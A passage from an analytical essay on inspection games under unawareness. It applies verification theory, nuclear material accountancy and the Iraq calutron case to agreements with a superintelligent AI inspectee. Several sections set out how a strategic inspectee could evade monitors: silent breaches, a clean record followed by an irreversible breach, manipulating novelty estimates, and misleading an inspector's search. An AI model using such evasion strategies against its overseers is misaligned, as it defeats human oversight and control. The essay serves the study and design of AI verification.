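A patient inspectee might also take U first and switch to the silent breach afterwards, which would be worth 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 if finding U did not also lead the inspector to the silent breach. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies a principal who designs a contract for a better-informed agent. Once the agent makes the principal aware of something new, she must realise that she had missed it, and she may suspect that she is missing more. Let d be the probability that such a suspicion leads the inspector to the silent breach.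 Taking U first is then worth 10 + 18(1 − d), which falls below 20, the value of starting with the silent breach, when d exceeds about 0.44. An inspector who searches widely after a scandal therefore gives the inspectee a reason to avoid scandals and keep to the silent breach.

None of this arises when the inspector knows every kind of breach. Von Stengel shows that in the standard game, her best strategy stays the same even if she never learns of violations in the periods when she did not inspect. Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, prove that play approaches Nash equilibrium as players become more patient and longer-lived. Their players choose from a fixed list of actions and know every outcome that each action could have. Patient players experiment because the loss from a short trial is small compared with the benefit of using the result over a long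 future. But an inspector, however patient, cannot try out a test for a breach she has no concept of.

### What a clean record shows

Inspectors often treat years without a finding as evidence of compliance, and for K they are right to. Suppose an outside observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the inspectee commits K in every period. If it does, and the inspection rate is 0.25, the chance of ten periods without a finding is 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 6 per cent. After ten such periods, the observer's estimate should drop from 30 per cent to about 2 per cent.

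Now suppose the observer also knows about the silent breach and gives it the same 30 per cent chance. The record is just as likely to be clean with the silent breach as without it, so the estimate is still 30 per cent after ten clean periods or a thousand. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) contains a general lemma to this effect. If two situations look the same to a monitor and only one of them has a certain property, a monitor that relies on what it observes must either miss some cases of the property or raise false alarms.

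If an inspectee compares payoffs, its record of never cheating in the known ways does not show that it is honest in general. At a rate above 0.25, an inspectee expects to do worse by committing K than by complying, so an honest inspectee and a dishonest one both avoid it. The clean record then shows that deterrence works against K, but the dishonest inspectee may still commit violations the inspector has not thought of. The record would be good evidence of general honesty if cheating came from carelessness or habit, because a careless party would have committed K at some point.

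Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the AI company assesses its own models, uses an argument of this type to claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One of the four grounds for the claim is experience with earlier models, and the strength of this ground depends on how likely misalignment in those models was to be noticed. Anthropic also lists reasons for doubt, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

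Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight, so it does not independently test whether misalignment in earlier models would have become apparent.

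### Breaches that leave no next round

Discovery helps the inspector only if she can use what she has learned. In the delegation example, player 1 loses one round and then protects herself. Likewise, a rule-maker can keep closing loopholes after others exploit them only if she can survive the losses. If a single breach destroys what the agreement was meant to protect, or puts the inspectee beyond punishment, the inspector learns of it too late to use the knowledge.

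In the example, an inspectee that must choose between the silent breach and one irreversible breach prefers the irreversible one whenever its gain from that breach exceeds 20, however conspicuous the breach is. But it may be able to do both, committing the silent breach for years while it builds up a clean record, then committing the irreversible breach at the end. The inspector would have had no warning from the record or from anything she had discovered about other breaches. This is one good reason to assess reversible and irreversible threats separately, as Anthropic does.

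### How silence can break

The calculation above assumes that the silent breach is never noticed, but the inspector may eventually notice the steady losses it causes. Suppose the inspector's results vary from period to period for ordinary reasons, with a standard deviation of 20. An average loss of 4 is then two standard errors from zero after 100 periods. That is late, since the inspectee needs only seven unnoticed periods to gain about 10.4, which is more than it would get with U.

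Someone also has to calculate the average. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, argue that people attend to data that are relevant under their model of the world, while the data most likely to contradict that model are irrelevant under it. One of their examples is a patient who believes that she rarely recovers quickly from a cold without medicine. She watches how fast she recovers when she takes it, pays no attention when she doesn't, and so never finds out that it does nothing. In the paper's model, people can freely look up past data, so her error persists because she doesn't pay attention to them. An inspector who believes that K is the only way to cheat has just as little reason to add up small losses.

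Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues also describe "incidental learning", in which someone discovers an error through data they collect for another purpose. A shopkeeper who tracks profits will probably notice a wrong forecast of sales at the current price. He is less likely to notice a wrong forecast for a price he has never charged, even if that error costs him more. For the inspector, this means that a silent breach is most likely to come to light when its damage affects figures that somebody already checks.

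Even when the inspector sees a loss, she may attribute it to the wrong cause. If the inspectee commits U in a period without an inspection, the damage is 20, exactly what K would have caused, so she can blame K. Her model fails to explain the damage only if she inspects and finds no K. If she keeps inspecting at a rate of 0.25, U survives for four periods on average and is worth 10/(1 − 0.9 × 0.75), or about 30.8, to the inspectee, which is more than the silent breach. If she instead responds to the first loss by inspecting in every period, U lasts two periods at most and is worth 16.75. The inspectee therefore prefers the silent breach only if the inspector follows up on her losses.

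An inspector who misattributes losses can also fail to ever settle on one explanation. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent who chooses repeatedly between two actions and considers two theories. Under each theory, one action succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, but the better action differs between the theories. Both actions actually succeed half the time. Whichever action she chooses, the results gradually favour the theory under which the other is better, so she keeps switching forever. An inspector could move her visits between two suspected sites in the same way while the losses came from neither.

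A more open-minded inspector would compare her model with rival explanations. Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, studies an agent who does this and switches models when a rival fits the data better by a set margin. Ba proves that a wrong model can persist against every possible rival, including the true one, exactly when it supports a self-confirming equilibrium that the agent's behaviour can settle into. In one application, extremely pessimistic investors stay out of the stock market and so never see evidence against their pessimism, while extreme optimists trade and gradually learn the truth. The wrong model is guaranteed to persist only if the agent already holds firm beliefs within it; otherwise, some rival could displace it. If an experienced inspector faced a silent breach and a colleague suggested the correct explanation, it would fit the data no better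 than her own.

The inspectee can make mistakes too, because it has to predict what will surprise the inspector. If she has a one in nine chance of noticing the silent breach in each period, the breach is worth the same as U, and at any higher chance it is worth less. An inspectee that chooses the silent breach because it believes the chance is zero, when it is 0.2, can expect only about 7.1 and would have done better with U. A superintelligence would probably judge a familiar inspector well, but a new one may be harder to predict. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues find that people who start out unsure of basic facts sometimes catch errors that confident people miss, because they pay attention to more of the feedback. Rotating inspectors could therefore raise the chance of detection, though by less if the newcomers have all trained on the same list of breaches.

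## Planning for breaches the inspector suspects but cannot name

Up to now, the inspector has believed that her list of possible breaches is complete. A more experienced inspector may doubt this because past breaches have surprised her. She suspects that the inspectee could commit a breach she has never thought of. Game theorists call this awareness of unawareness. She can then assign a probability to her list being incomplete, which is all that some of her decisions require.

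### Grounds for suspicion

An inspector can suspect that there is a breach she is unaware of, even though naming it would make her aware of it. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2018) gives a logic in which such a suspicion is consistent. In one of its examples, a family doctor refers a patient to an oncologist. The doctor knows that the oncologist is aware of something useful that he himself is not, but there is no particular treatment that he knows he is unaware of.

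Grant and Quiggin add to their earlier argument from past surprises that experience can never refute the suspicion, because nobody can observe that nothing is missing. Their second argument is that an inspector sees colleagues miss things that are obvious to her, and has little reason to think she is the exception. They allow that someone who reasons better than others about a problem may consider herself an exception, but a human facing a superintelligence could hardly claim that.

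They also warn that a player who suspected gaps everywhere could never decide anything. Their "small world principle" therefore lets her trust her model when the rest of the game is simple enough. If every relevant possibility so far has come to her attention at least five moves before it mattered, she may infer that she has thought of everything relevant to a game that will end within five moves. This suits a player who notices her surprises, but an inspector who has failed to notice a breach for years would count those years as evidence that she foresees everything.

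### A move without a name

Halpern and Rêgo represent the suspicion by adding a placeholder to the player's own version of the game, which they call a virtual move. In the running example, the inspector's tree now has three branches where the inspectee chooses: comply, commit K, or do something else. She cannot draw what follows the third branch, so she ends it with her best guess at the payoffs. Halpern and Rêgo compare this to a chess program, which searches a certain number of moves ahead and then scores the position instead of playing the game out.

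There may be no such breach, or several, and the real consequences may look nothing like the ones the inspector imagined. The analyst's tree contains no placeholder moves, because the analyst knows every action. A player can also add placeholder moves for actions of her own that she has not yet thought of. For example, an inspector might expect to think of better tests next year, which Halpern and Rêgo mention as a reason to put off a decision. They prove that games with placeholder moves always have a generalized Nash equilibrium, so the earlier solution method still works.

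Their own example comes from war. A side that cannot conceive of the enemy's new technology may still believe it faces some enemy move that it does not understand. They remark that this belief may encourage peace overtures. The suspicion can therefore affect the decision whether to fight, but it does not help the generals decide where to place their defences.

Schipper sketches a similar extension of his discovery model, with moves labelled "something" and "another thing". In his example, a player can stop and collect 4, or go on and take an option that seems to guarantee only 3. If he suspects nothing, he stops. If he thinks the other player may have an unknown move that would benefit them both, and values it highly enough, he goes on and discovers it. An inspector usually expects the unknown move to hurt her, so the same reasoning gives her a reason to stop. Schipper takes the payoffs of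 the imaginary moves as given and does not explain how a player arrives at them. He adds that, once play has settled into a self-confirming equilibrium, a player can remain suspicious only if she has decided not to investigate further.

### Whether to sign

A placeholder move is most useful when the inspector's side is deciding whether to sign the agreement. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agreement brings her side 3 per period. She announces the usual inspection rate of 0.25, which deters K and reduces her payoff by 0.5 on average. She also adds a placeholder move that does 20 in damage, like U, and assigns it probability u. Signing is worth 3 − 0.5 − 20u per period, compared with 0 for refusing, so she should sign only if u is below 0.125.

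Halpern and colleagues, whose example of the colonial governor and the praying tribe appeared earlier, derive a formula of the same form in their work on causal models. Their agent assigns each action a probability of leading to something unforeseeable, and assigns the unforeseeable a single value, v\*. She values an action at the average of v\* and its value under her present model, weighted by that probability. If the inspector ignores later periods and sets v\* = 2.5 − 20 = −17.5, signing is worth −17.5u + 2.5(1 − u), which again equals 2.5 − 20u. In the full model, the agent also revises the probability of surprise after each observation, and her behaviour settles only when that probability stops changing. Halpern and colleagues leave games, in which another player decides whether to surprise her, to future work.

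Whether the inspector should sign depends on the guessed damage as much as on u. If the breach is the silent one from the previous section, which does her 4 units of damage per period, she should sign whenever u is below 0.625. If the damage is 2,000, she should sign only if u is below about 0.001. An inspector who cannot name the breach has no better basis for guessing its damage than for guessing its probability. If the worst outcome has no obvious limit, she can conclude from the calculation only that she should refuse unless she is almost certain that her list is complete.

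Whether the inspector should sign also depends on whether she can leave. Suppose the inspectee has such a breach with probability u and, if so, uses it in every period. If she values next period's payoff at 0.9 of this period's, as the inspectee did earlier, an agreement without the breach is worth 2.5/(1 − 0.9) = 25. If the breach exists but she notices the damage at once and withdraws, she loses only 17.5, so signing is worthwhile for any u below about 0.59. If she never notices the damage, she loses 175 and the threshold is 0.125 again. A trial period is therefore valuable when the damage is visible and bearable, but a patient inspectee that knows it is on trial can behave well until the trial ends.

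The inspector can sign an agreement that covers only part of an activity. Suppose she can open a share s of it to the inspectee, and that the benefit is proportional to s while the damage grows with s², because an inspectee that controls more parts can combine them. The audit still costs 0.5. At u = 0.15, the full agreement loses an average of 0.5 per period, but an agreement covering half the activity gains 0.25. She could also sign the full agreement and keep something in reserve, such as spare capacity that the inspectee cannot reach. If the reserve costs 1 per period and reduces the damage from 20 to 8, the full agreement gains 0.3 at the same u. The reserve is worth its cost whenever u exceeds about 0.083.

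Some regulators would want a simpler rule, such as the precautionary principle. Grant and Quiggin defend it by arguing that, if most surprises are unpleasant, analysing only the known risks makes a poorly understood option look better than it is. The strong form of the principle excludes any option that could bring an unfavourable surprise when a safe alternative exists, so the inspector would refuse whenever u is above zero. Grant and Quiggin show that this rule helps only if the player would otherwise have ended up worse off than with the safe option, which only someone aware of the whole game could check. They also describe a procedural version, in which the party proposing a poorly understood project must convince the regulator that it has considered every relevant possibility. A superintelligence might be able to convince an inspector of this even if it were false.

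If everyone followed such rules, they might never trade or sign anything. Grant and Quiggin answer that a player should refuse a deal when she would apparently gain only through the loss of a partner who may know something she does not. If the deal looks good for both sides, given what each is aware of, neither has a general reason to expect the benefit to disappear if they were aware of everything. This reply is persuasive when both traders are ignorant of something, but it is weaker when one side is aware of nearly everything the other is and much more, because that side can pick out the agreements whose hidden flaws favour it.

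None of these calculations helps the inspector choose which sites to visit or which instruments to bring, because the placeholder move has no location and leaves no described trace. She could spread extra visits evenly over all the sites, but she would pay for each one, and they help only if she would recognise the breach when she saw it. Some tests work even if she cannot name the breach, but she has to find them by other means.

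### Where the probability could come from

The inspector's willingness to bet is one possible source for u. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, build a theory of choice in which a person adds "none of the above" to her list of possible consequences. With two actions and two known consequences, each action can then lead to three results, making nine combinations. She can fully describe four of them, and the other five each include at least one unknown consequence. The bets she accepts reveal how likely she thinks those five are. These bets must pay out in things she already knows, and must be possible to settle afterwards.

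When she discovers a new consequence, "none of the above" comes to mean whatever is still missing. The relative likelihoods of the events she could already describe stay the same, a property Karni and Vierø call reverse Bayesianism. Her expectation of further surprises can rise or fall. Each newly mapped region of the Earth left fewer to find, but the discovery of the structure of DNA raised new questions and made people feel more ignorant. Karni and Vierø also assign a utility to the unknown, which is low for someone who fears it and high for someone excited by it. In the signing decision, the guessed damage of 20 serves as this utility.

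*An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the framework to long-term decisions, which suits an agreement meant to last. *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness* (2011) describes another attitude, ignorance aversion, towards uncertain payoffs that arise from factors a person is unaware of.

The theory fits inspection imperfectly. Karni and Vierø model unknown consequences and leave the discovery of unknown acts to later work, but a new way of stealing plutonium is an unknown act with a familiar consequence, missing plutonium. No one could settle a bet on a silent breach, either. More fundamentally, bets show only what the inspector believes, and they do not give her a good reason for her estimate of u if she lacks one.

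An estimate based on records of past violations seems more objective. Suppose inspectors of similar agreements have recorded 200 violations of 30 types, and 12 of those types occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of types seen once by the number of observations, which gives a 12/200, or 6 per cent, chance that the next violation will be of a type not yet on record. If one of the 200 violations is removed at random, its type is absent from the other 199 only if it is one of the 12 seen once, which happens 6 per cent of the time. The chance is almost the same for the next violation, which is compared with 200 past violations instead of 199.

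Software testers use this estimate to decide when to stop. In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program many random inputs and records how the program behaves. If 12 behaviours have each occurred once in 200,000 inputs, the next input has about a 0.006 per cent chance of producing a new behaviour, so more testing of the same kind will find little. The estimate applies only to the kind of input the tool generates, and an attacker may choose a different kind.

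Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies a family of rules for the same problem. After T observations of k different types, the chance that the next one is of a new type is (αk + θ)/(T + θ). Here θ reflects how strongly a person initially expects novelty, and α reflects how much past novelty leads her to expect more. Setting α to 0 and θ to 1 gives De Morgan's 1838 rule, under which the record of 200 violations gives a chance of 1/201, or about 0.5 per cent. Raising α to 0.3 makes it about 5 per cent. Schipper shows how to work out α and θ from a person's choices, so two inspectors with the same record can reasonably differ by a factor of ten. He thinks subjective rules are appropriate for risks that could devastate civilisation, because the written record of human creativity is so short.

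If the inspector accepts 6 per cent, she still needs to know how often violations happen. If they happen in half of all periods, the chance of a new type in any given period is 3 per cent. This is well below the threshold of 12.5 per cent, so she would sign.

But all these estimates assume that each new observation arises in the same way as the earlier ones, and an inspectee that chooses its violations can break this assumption. It could hold U back and commit only known violations, each several times. The record would then contain no type seen only once, and the Good–Turing estimate would be zero the day before it committed U. If the inspectee wanted the inspector to waste money on precautions, it could raise the estimate by committing a dozen harmless violations, each of a new type. The estimates also miss silent breaches, which never enter the record.

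The estimate also measures the wrong thing for an inspectee that compares payoffs. Such an inspectee uses any breach it expects to get away with, so u is the probability that it has found one. The frequency of new types among past violations is at best indirect evidence of that probability. The evidence is better when many inspectees act independently and ignore the record, as careless taxpayers do. Incidents with weaker AI systems might likewise show how often such systems surprise their inspectors. But they would be a poor guide to a superintelligence, which could find breaches that no weaker system could and would know how the inspectors make their estimates.

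### Searching for the missing action

The inspector can search for unknown breaches instead of guessing how likely they are. She cannot calculate what the search will bring because she doesn't know what she might find. Grant and Quiggin suggest setting a research budget. The inspector would then choose a project with uncertain discoveries over a safer one if its expected net cost, based on what she already knows, stays within that budget. An observer aware of every possibility would approve of this rule if the unforeseen discoveries were worth more than the budget on average, and if the projects that looked better beforehand also tended to bring larger surprises.

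Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, work out when a search can succeed. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model of repeated choice. In each state, the decision maker picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with some probability. The paper adds actions that the decision maker is unaware of and an "explore" action, which represents thinking or experimenting. Exploring leaves her in the same state but may reveal a missing action, which she can then try out to learn its effects. The missing actions are her own, such as movements that a robot's designers have not thought of. An inspector could therefore apply the model directly to a search for new tests. The rest of this section applies it more loosely, to a search for the inspectee's breaches.

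The central quantity is the discovery probability D(j, t), the chance that the t-th attempt succeeds when j actions are missing and all earlier attempts have failed. It can rise with t, as when someone looking for the power button on a new phone has less and less surface left to check, or fall, as when a mathematician looking for a proof begins to doubt that there is one. It stays constant if each attempt is a random trial in a fixed space of possibilities.

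The decision maker can learn to play almost as well as if she had known every action from the start, provided the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … grows without limit. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, then in some cases no learning method can achieve this.

Suppose the inspector is unaware of exactly one action. If her t-th attempt to discover it succeeds with probability 1/(t + 1), the sum of these probabilities grows without limit, though slowly. The chance that t attempts all fail is also 1/(t + 1), so it is 1 per cent after 99 attempts. If the probability is instead 1/(t + 1)², the sum is finite, and the chance that t attempts all fail is (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)). That chance is 75 per cent after one attempt and about 55 per cent after ten, and it never falls to 50 per cent, however long she searches. This holds even if she knows that exactly one action is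 missing and what its payoff would be.

A sum that grows without limit may still grow too slowly to be useful. If it grows like the logarithm of the number of attempts, the time needed is polynomial in 1/δ, where δ is the chance of failure the inspector will accept. If it grows only like the logarithm of that logarithm, the time needed is exponential in 1/δ.

Searching for unknown actions works well when the space of possible actions is finite and well understood. Halpern and colleagues give the example of learning to fly a helicopter, where a random search of the possible control settings has a constant chance of success. They also note that a search for a proof is, in principle, a search through English texts, since English can describe every proof technique. An inspector could treat breaches in the same way and sample texts at random up to some length. The sum of her chances over repeated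 attempts would grow without limit, but each chance would be so small that the guarantee of eventual success would be worthless. She would also have to recognise a breach from its description, and Yudkowsky's 11th-century householder could not have recognised an air conditioner from a sketch.

Guidance might shorten the inspector's search. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) extends the results to continuous problems, such as controlling a humanoid robot, and analyses learning when exploration is more guided. In an inspection, the inspectee could provide the best guidance, but it has a strong incentive to mislead the inspector.

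A hostile inspectee also undermines the theorem. In the model, the decision maker is given D in advance. It depends on how many actions are missing and how often she has looked, and nobody changes it in response to her search. But an inspectee that watches her search can move or disguise whatever she is getting close to. Halpern and colleagues build on an earlier learning algorithm, R-MAX, which can handle opponents in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but requires the player to know every available action. Their extension removes that requirement but no longer includes an opponent.

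A small change in D can reverse the inspector's decision. Suppose she starts with u at 0.2, which is too high to sign, so she searches first. She believes that each search has a 5 per cent chance of finding the breach if it exists, so 90 searches would miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. After 90 searches without a find, she lowers u to about 0.002 and signs. But if the inspectee learned enough from each search to cut the next one's chance of success by a tenth, the 90 searches had a 60 per cent chance of missing the breach. Her estimate should then have fallen only to about 0.13, still above the threshold.

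## Checking outcomes and accounts instead of known methods of cheating

An inspector does not need to think of a method of cheating if every method must change something she measures. In the spent-fuel store described earlier, an operator who gets around the seals still leaves a fuel element missing, which the yearly stock-taking reveals. This is an outcome test, a check of results, traces or quantities that does not depend on how the inspectee carried out the breach.

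An outcome test lets the inspector describe the inspectee's possible actions by their results. In her model, the action "remove 8 kilograms of plutonium" covers every way of doing so, including those she has never thought of. She can assign that action a probability, test for it and announce a penalty for it, even if she is unaware of the method used.

### Material accountancy

Nuclear inspectors use an outcome test called material accountancy, which works much like a shop's stock-taking. The inspector draws a boundary around a plant or part of one. She measures the stock inside it at the start of a period, everything that enters and leaves, and the stock at the end. The material unaccounted for, or MUF, is then:

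MUF = opening stock + net receipts − closing stock

Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, base material accountancy on the conservation of matter. Material that has entered the area is either still there or has left. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg, it should end with 110 kg. If the inspector finds only 102 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 8 kg. The formula uses only these amounts, so the MUF is the same whether a worker carried the plutonium out in a lunchbox or the operator used a technique unknown to science.

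Because of measurement errors, the MUF is rarely zero even in an honest plant. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 2 kg and the inspector accepts a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest periods. She then raises an alarm when the MUF exceeds 1.645 × 2, or about 3.3 kg. A loss of M kg raises the average MUF by M, so she detects it with probability Φ(M/2 − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table adds the payoffs from the running example, assuming that the inspectee gains 10 from an undetected loss of any size.

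| Plutonium removed | Chance of detection | Inspectee's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 0.13 | 5.0 |
| 2 kg | 0.26 | −0.4 |
| 4 kg | 0.64 | −15.5 |
| 8 kg | 0.99 | −29.6 |

With these payoffs, deterrence needs a detection probability of 0.25, which corresponds to a loss of about 1.9 kg, so smaller losses are not deterred. This limit would fall to 1.2 kg if the inspector accepted false alarms 10 per cent of the time, and rise to 3.3 kg if she accepted them only 1 per cent of the time.

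The limit also grows with the amount of material the plant handles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes the measurement error it expects at each type of plant, which is 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing. The error would therefore be 2 kg in a plant that handles 200 kg in a period, and 8 kg in one that handles 800 kg. In the larger plant, the inspector would detect the loss of 8 kg, enough for a bomb, with a probability of only 0.26. Sealed casks and whole fuel elements are easier to account for because she can count them, so any MUF other than zero points to a mistake or a theft.

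An operator could also take the plutonium slowly. If he removes 1.6 kg in each of five periods, the chance of detection in any one period is only 0.20. The inspector can respond by adding up the MUFs. Each intermediate stock is the closing stock of one period and the opening stock of the next, so it cancels out of the sum, along with its measurement error. If most of the error comes from the stock-takings, the total still has an error of about 2 kg, and she detects the combined loss of 8 kg with probability 0.99. If most of it comes from independent measurements of receipts and shipments, the error grows to about 4.5 kg and the probability falls to 0.56. Avenhaus and Zamir prove that this cumulative test is the inspector's equilibrium strategy when it doesn't matter how soon she detects a loss. In their model the operator chooses only how much to take in each period, so the proof covers any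 route he might use to remove it. But the inspector has to wait for the total, and the operator may have built a bomb by then.

She also has to decide what to do after an alarm. If every alarm brings the full penalty of 30, an honest inspectee loses 1.5 per period on average, which makes compliance less attractive. Deterrence then needs a detection probability of about 0.29, and the smallest deterred loss rises to 2.2 kg. Avenhaus (1982), in *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods*, expects a second stage of investigation to clear up false alarms, but notes that no precise procedures exist. The inspector's unawareness could matter again at this stage. If she may penalise only a loss that she can explain, an inspectee that used a route she had not conceived of goes unpunished even though the alarm was correct. To prevent this, the agreement would have to treat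 the unexplained loss itself as the violation, which would sometimes punish honest operators.

### Four conditions

The test depends on four conditions. First, the quantity must be conserved, or at least hard to replace, because an inspectee that can refill the stock can hide a loss. Second, the boundary must be closed, meaning that no relevant stock lies outside it and none can enter unrecorded. Unrecorded exits don't undermine the test, because it detects the loss they cause. Third, the measurements must be sound, so the inspector has to check some of the operator's figures with her own instruments. Fourth, the breach must require the quantity. The same conditions apply if an agreement ties the inspectee's reward to a measured outcome.

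An inspector can still be unaware of a way to violate any of these conditions, such as a trick that makes a scale read high. But her task is easier than before, because she has to think of the ways to fool a few instruments, which she can choose and duplicate, instead of all the ways to break the agreement. In some cases physics also limits what the inspectee can do, since no trick can create plutonium from nothing.

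### Iraq's secret enrichment programme

Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, and the IAEA inspected its declared reactors and fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. The accounts for that material were largely in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret programme to make nuclear weapons. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) put the programme's value at 5 to 10 billion dollars and its staff at about 27,000. Davis and Kay had both served on the inspections that uncovered it after the 1991 Gulf War.

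A uranium bomb requires uranium enriched in the isotope uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Iraq explored several enrichment methods from 1982 and relied mainly on electromagnetic separation. This method uses a calutron, a machine in which a magnet bends a beam of uranium ions. The lighter uranium-235 ions follow a tighter curve, so a separate collector can catch them.

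Hardly anyone expected a country to use calutrons. The United States had used them for the Hiroshima bomb but gave them up once it had a more efficient process, because they use a lot of electricity and work in batches. But Iraq had spare, cheap hydroelectric power. Its engineers started from unclassified American data and added computer controls designed to keep the machines running more than half the time. Export controls did not cover the parts. Iraq ordered the huge iron cores for the magnets from Europe in a rough form that would not arouse suspicion, and finished them at home. The Los Angeles Times (1991) remarked that the nuclear powers were watching the most advanced technologies, while Iraq chose the method that the scientific literature described most fully.

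None of this appeared in the accounts, because they covered only what Iraq had declared. After the war, the first inspectors quickly located most of the declared nuclear material. But *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that Iraq also had nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium it had never declared. The areas under inspection took up little more than a quarter of the Tuwaitha site, and Iraq built its early calutrons elsewhere on the site. *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1995), a study for the US Congress, explains that the IAEA did not check whether declarations were complete and assumed that national intelligence services would find secret plants. IAEA inspectors usually could not enter even the building next to one they inspected.

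The IAEA had the right to request special inspections but had never used it. Such rights easily go unused. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), nobody has conducted any of the "challenge inspections" that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

Iraq also cheated, on a tiny scale, using a reactor that the IAEA inspected. It put uranium into a fuel bundle meant only for display, irradiated it in the reactor, and extracted about 3 grams of plutonium. Because a reactor creates plutonium, the material accounts are accurate only if the operator reports what goes into the reactor.

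Several kinds of evidence exposed the calutrons in 1991. In May, inspectors visited Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, and noticed that its electricity supply was far too large for one. A defector then said that he had worked on a huge electromagnetic separation project, and veterans of the American calutron programme studied the inspectors' photographs of the site. On 28 June a team arrived unannounced at a military camp, but guards refused to let it in. From a water tower, inspectors saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Their colleagues chased the convoy and photographed the magnets on board, although Iraqi security men fired at them. Nine days later, Iraq declared its enrichment programmes.

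The inspectors had also wiped dust from equipment and walls with pieces of cloth. Laboratories found that the dust contained uranium with far less uranium-235 than the 0.3 per cent that commercial enrichment plants leave behind. Only electromagnetic or laser separation could have produced it, and the IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002) says that the electromagnetic method was no longer known to be in use anywhere. The analysts could see that no declared process explained the dust even if they had not suspected electromagnetic separation. It is hard to say how much the samples contributed to the discovery. The Office of Technology Assessment gives them a key part, while Davis and Kay put more weight on the defector and the convoy.

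Tarmiya was still far from producing enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Eight of a planned 70 separators were working when the bombing began, and Iraq declared a total output of about 600 grams of uranium, enriched to only 4 per cent on average. At full capacity, the plant could have made enough for one or two bombs a year.

Strictly speaking, the calutrons were not an unconceived breach, because experts knew the method and had dismissed it. The physicist André Gsponer (2001) says he worked out in 1979 that Iraq intended to use it, though he did not write a report on this until 1995, when the facts were public. The experts were closer to the decision maker in an earlier example who gives a possibility zero probability and changes her mind after one credible warning. They needed more than one warning, since some still found it hard to believe that Iraq had committed so much to calutrons after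 the inspectors began to find them. If the process had been new to science, the dust would have looked just as odd, but nobody could have said what had made it.

### Closing the boundary

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2 to help it find undeclared material and activities. Its existing powers allowed some of the new measures, including satellite images and environmental sampling, which means testing dust, water, soil or plants for traces of nuclear work. Kuhn and Fischer write in *Environmental Sampling Information* that sampling rests on the premise that every nuclear process leaks a little, however tightly it is sealed. Laboratories can identify less than a billionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium. The IAEA started taking routine swipe samples in 1996 and had sampled 81 facilities by the end of 1999. Earlier samples had already helped it conclude that North Korea's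 first declaration of plutonium did not match the reprocessing the country had carried out.

This premise generalises from known processes, and a cheat can take countermeasures. The Office of Technology Assessment lists filters, gas traps and storing liquid waste, and adds that a cheat might deliberately spread contamination to confuse the search. Sampling also produces false alarms. In Iraq, an American scientist seems to have carried particles from his own laboratory to several sites, and the concrete in one building contained almost as much uranium as some ores. Sampling works best inside or near a building that inspectors already suspect, because monitoring the air over a whole country is very expensive.

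Other measures required new legal powers. The IAEA's *Additional Protocol* describes how these measures became the Model Additional Protocol of May 1997, under which a state provides information about its whole fuel cycle, from mines to waste, and gives inspectors access to it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, inspectors can also ask to visit places the state has not declared if they give the government at least 24 hours' notice.

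By June 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 states, but completeness has remained much harder to establish than correctness. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. For 61 others it reached that conclusion only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material or activities. In 2026 the European Union still put the number of states with the broader conclusion at 75.

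### Accounting for chips, energy and computation

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 apply similar methods to agreements on AI. Most are meant to catch a state or company that trains a forbidden model. A superintelligent inspectee already exists and may not need to train anything, which affects what the accounts can reveal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and gives the usual reasons for counting computing power: training needs visible infrastructure, suppliers can restrict access to advanced chips, and inspectors can measure how much computation is done.

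Chips come closest to sealed casks, because inspectors can count them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry of chips combined with inspections of data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so a missing chip is hard to replace and inspectors can follow new ones from the factory. The weak point is that the count may leave some chips out, since earlier chips are already scattered around the world. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors could also be used for violations. If they could, they would be the equivalent of Iraq's undeclared uranium. Even a complete count would not show what the chips are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore requires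 operators to declare the work their chips perform, and suggests checking a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic for clues.

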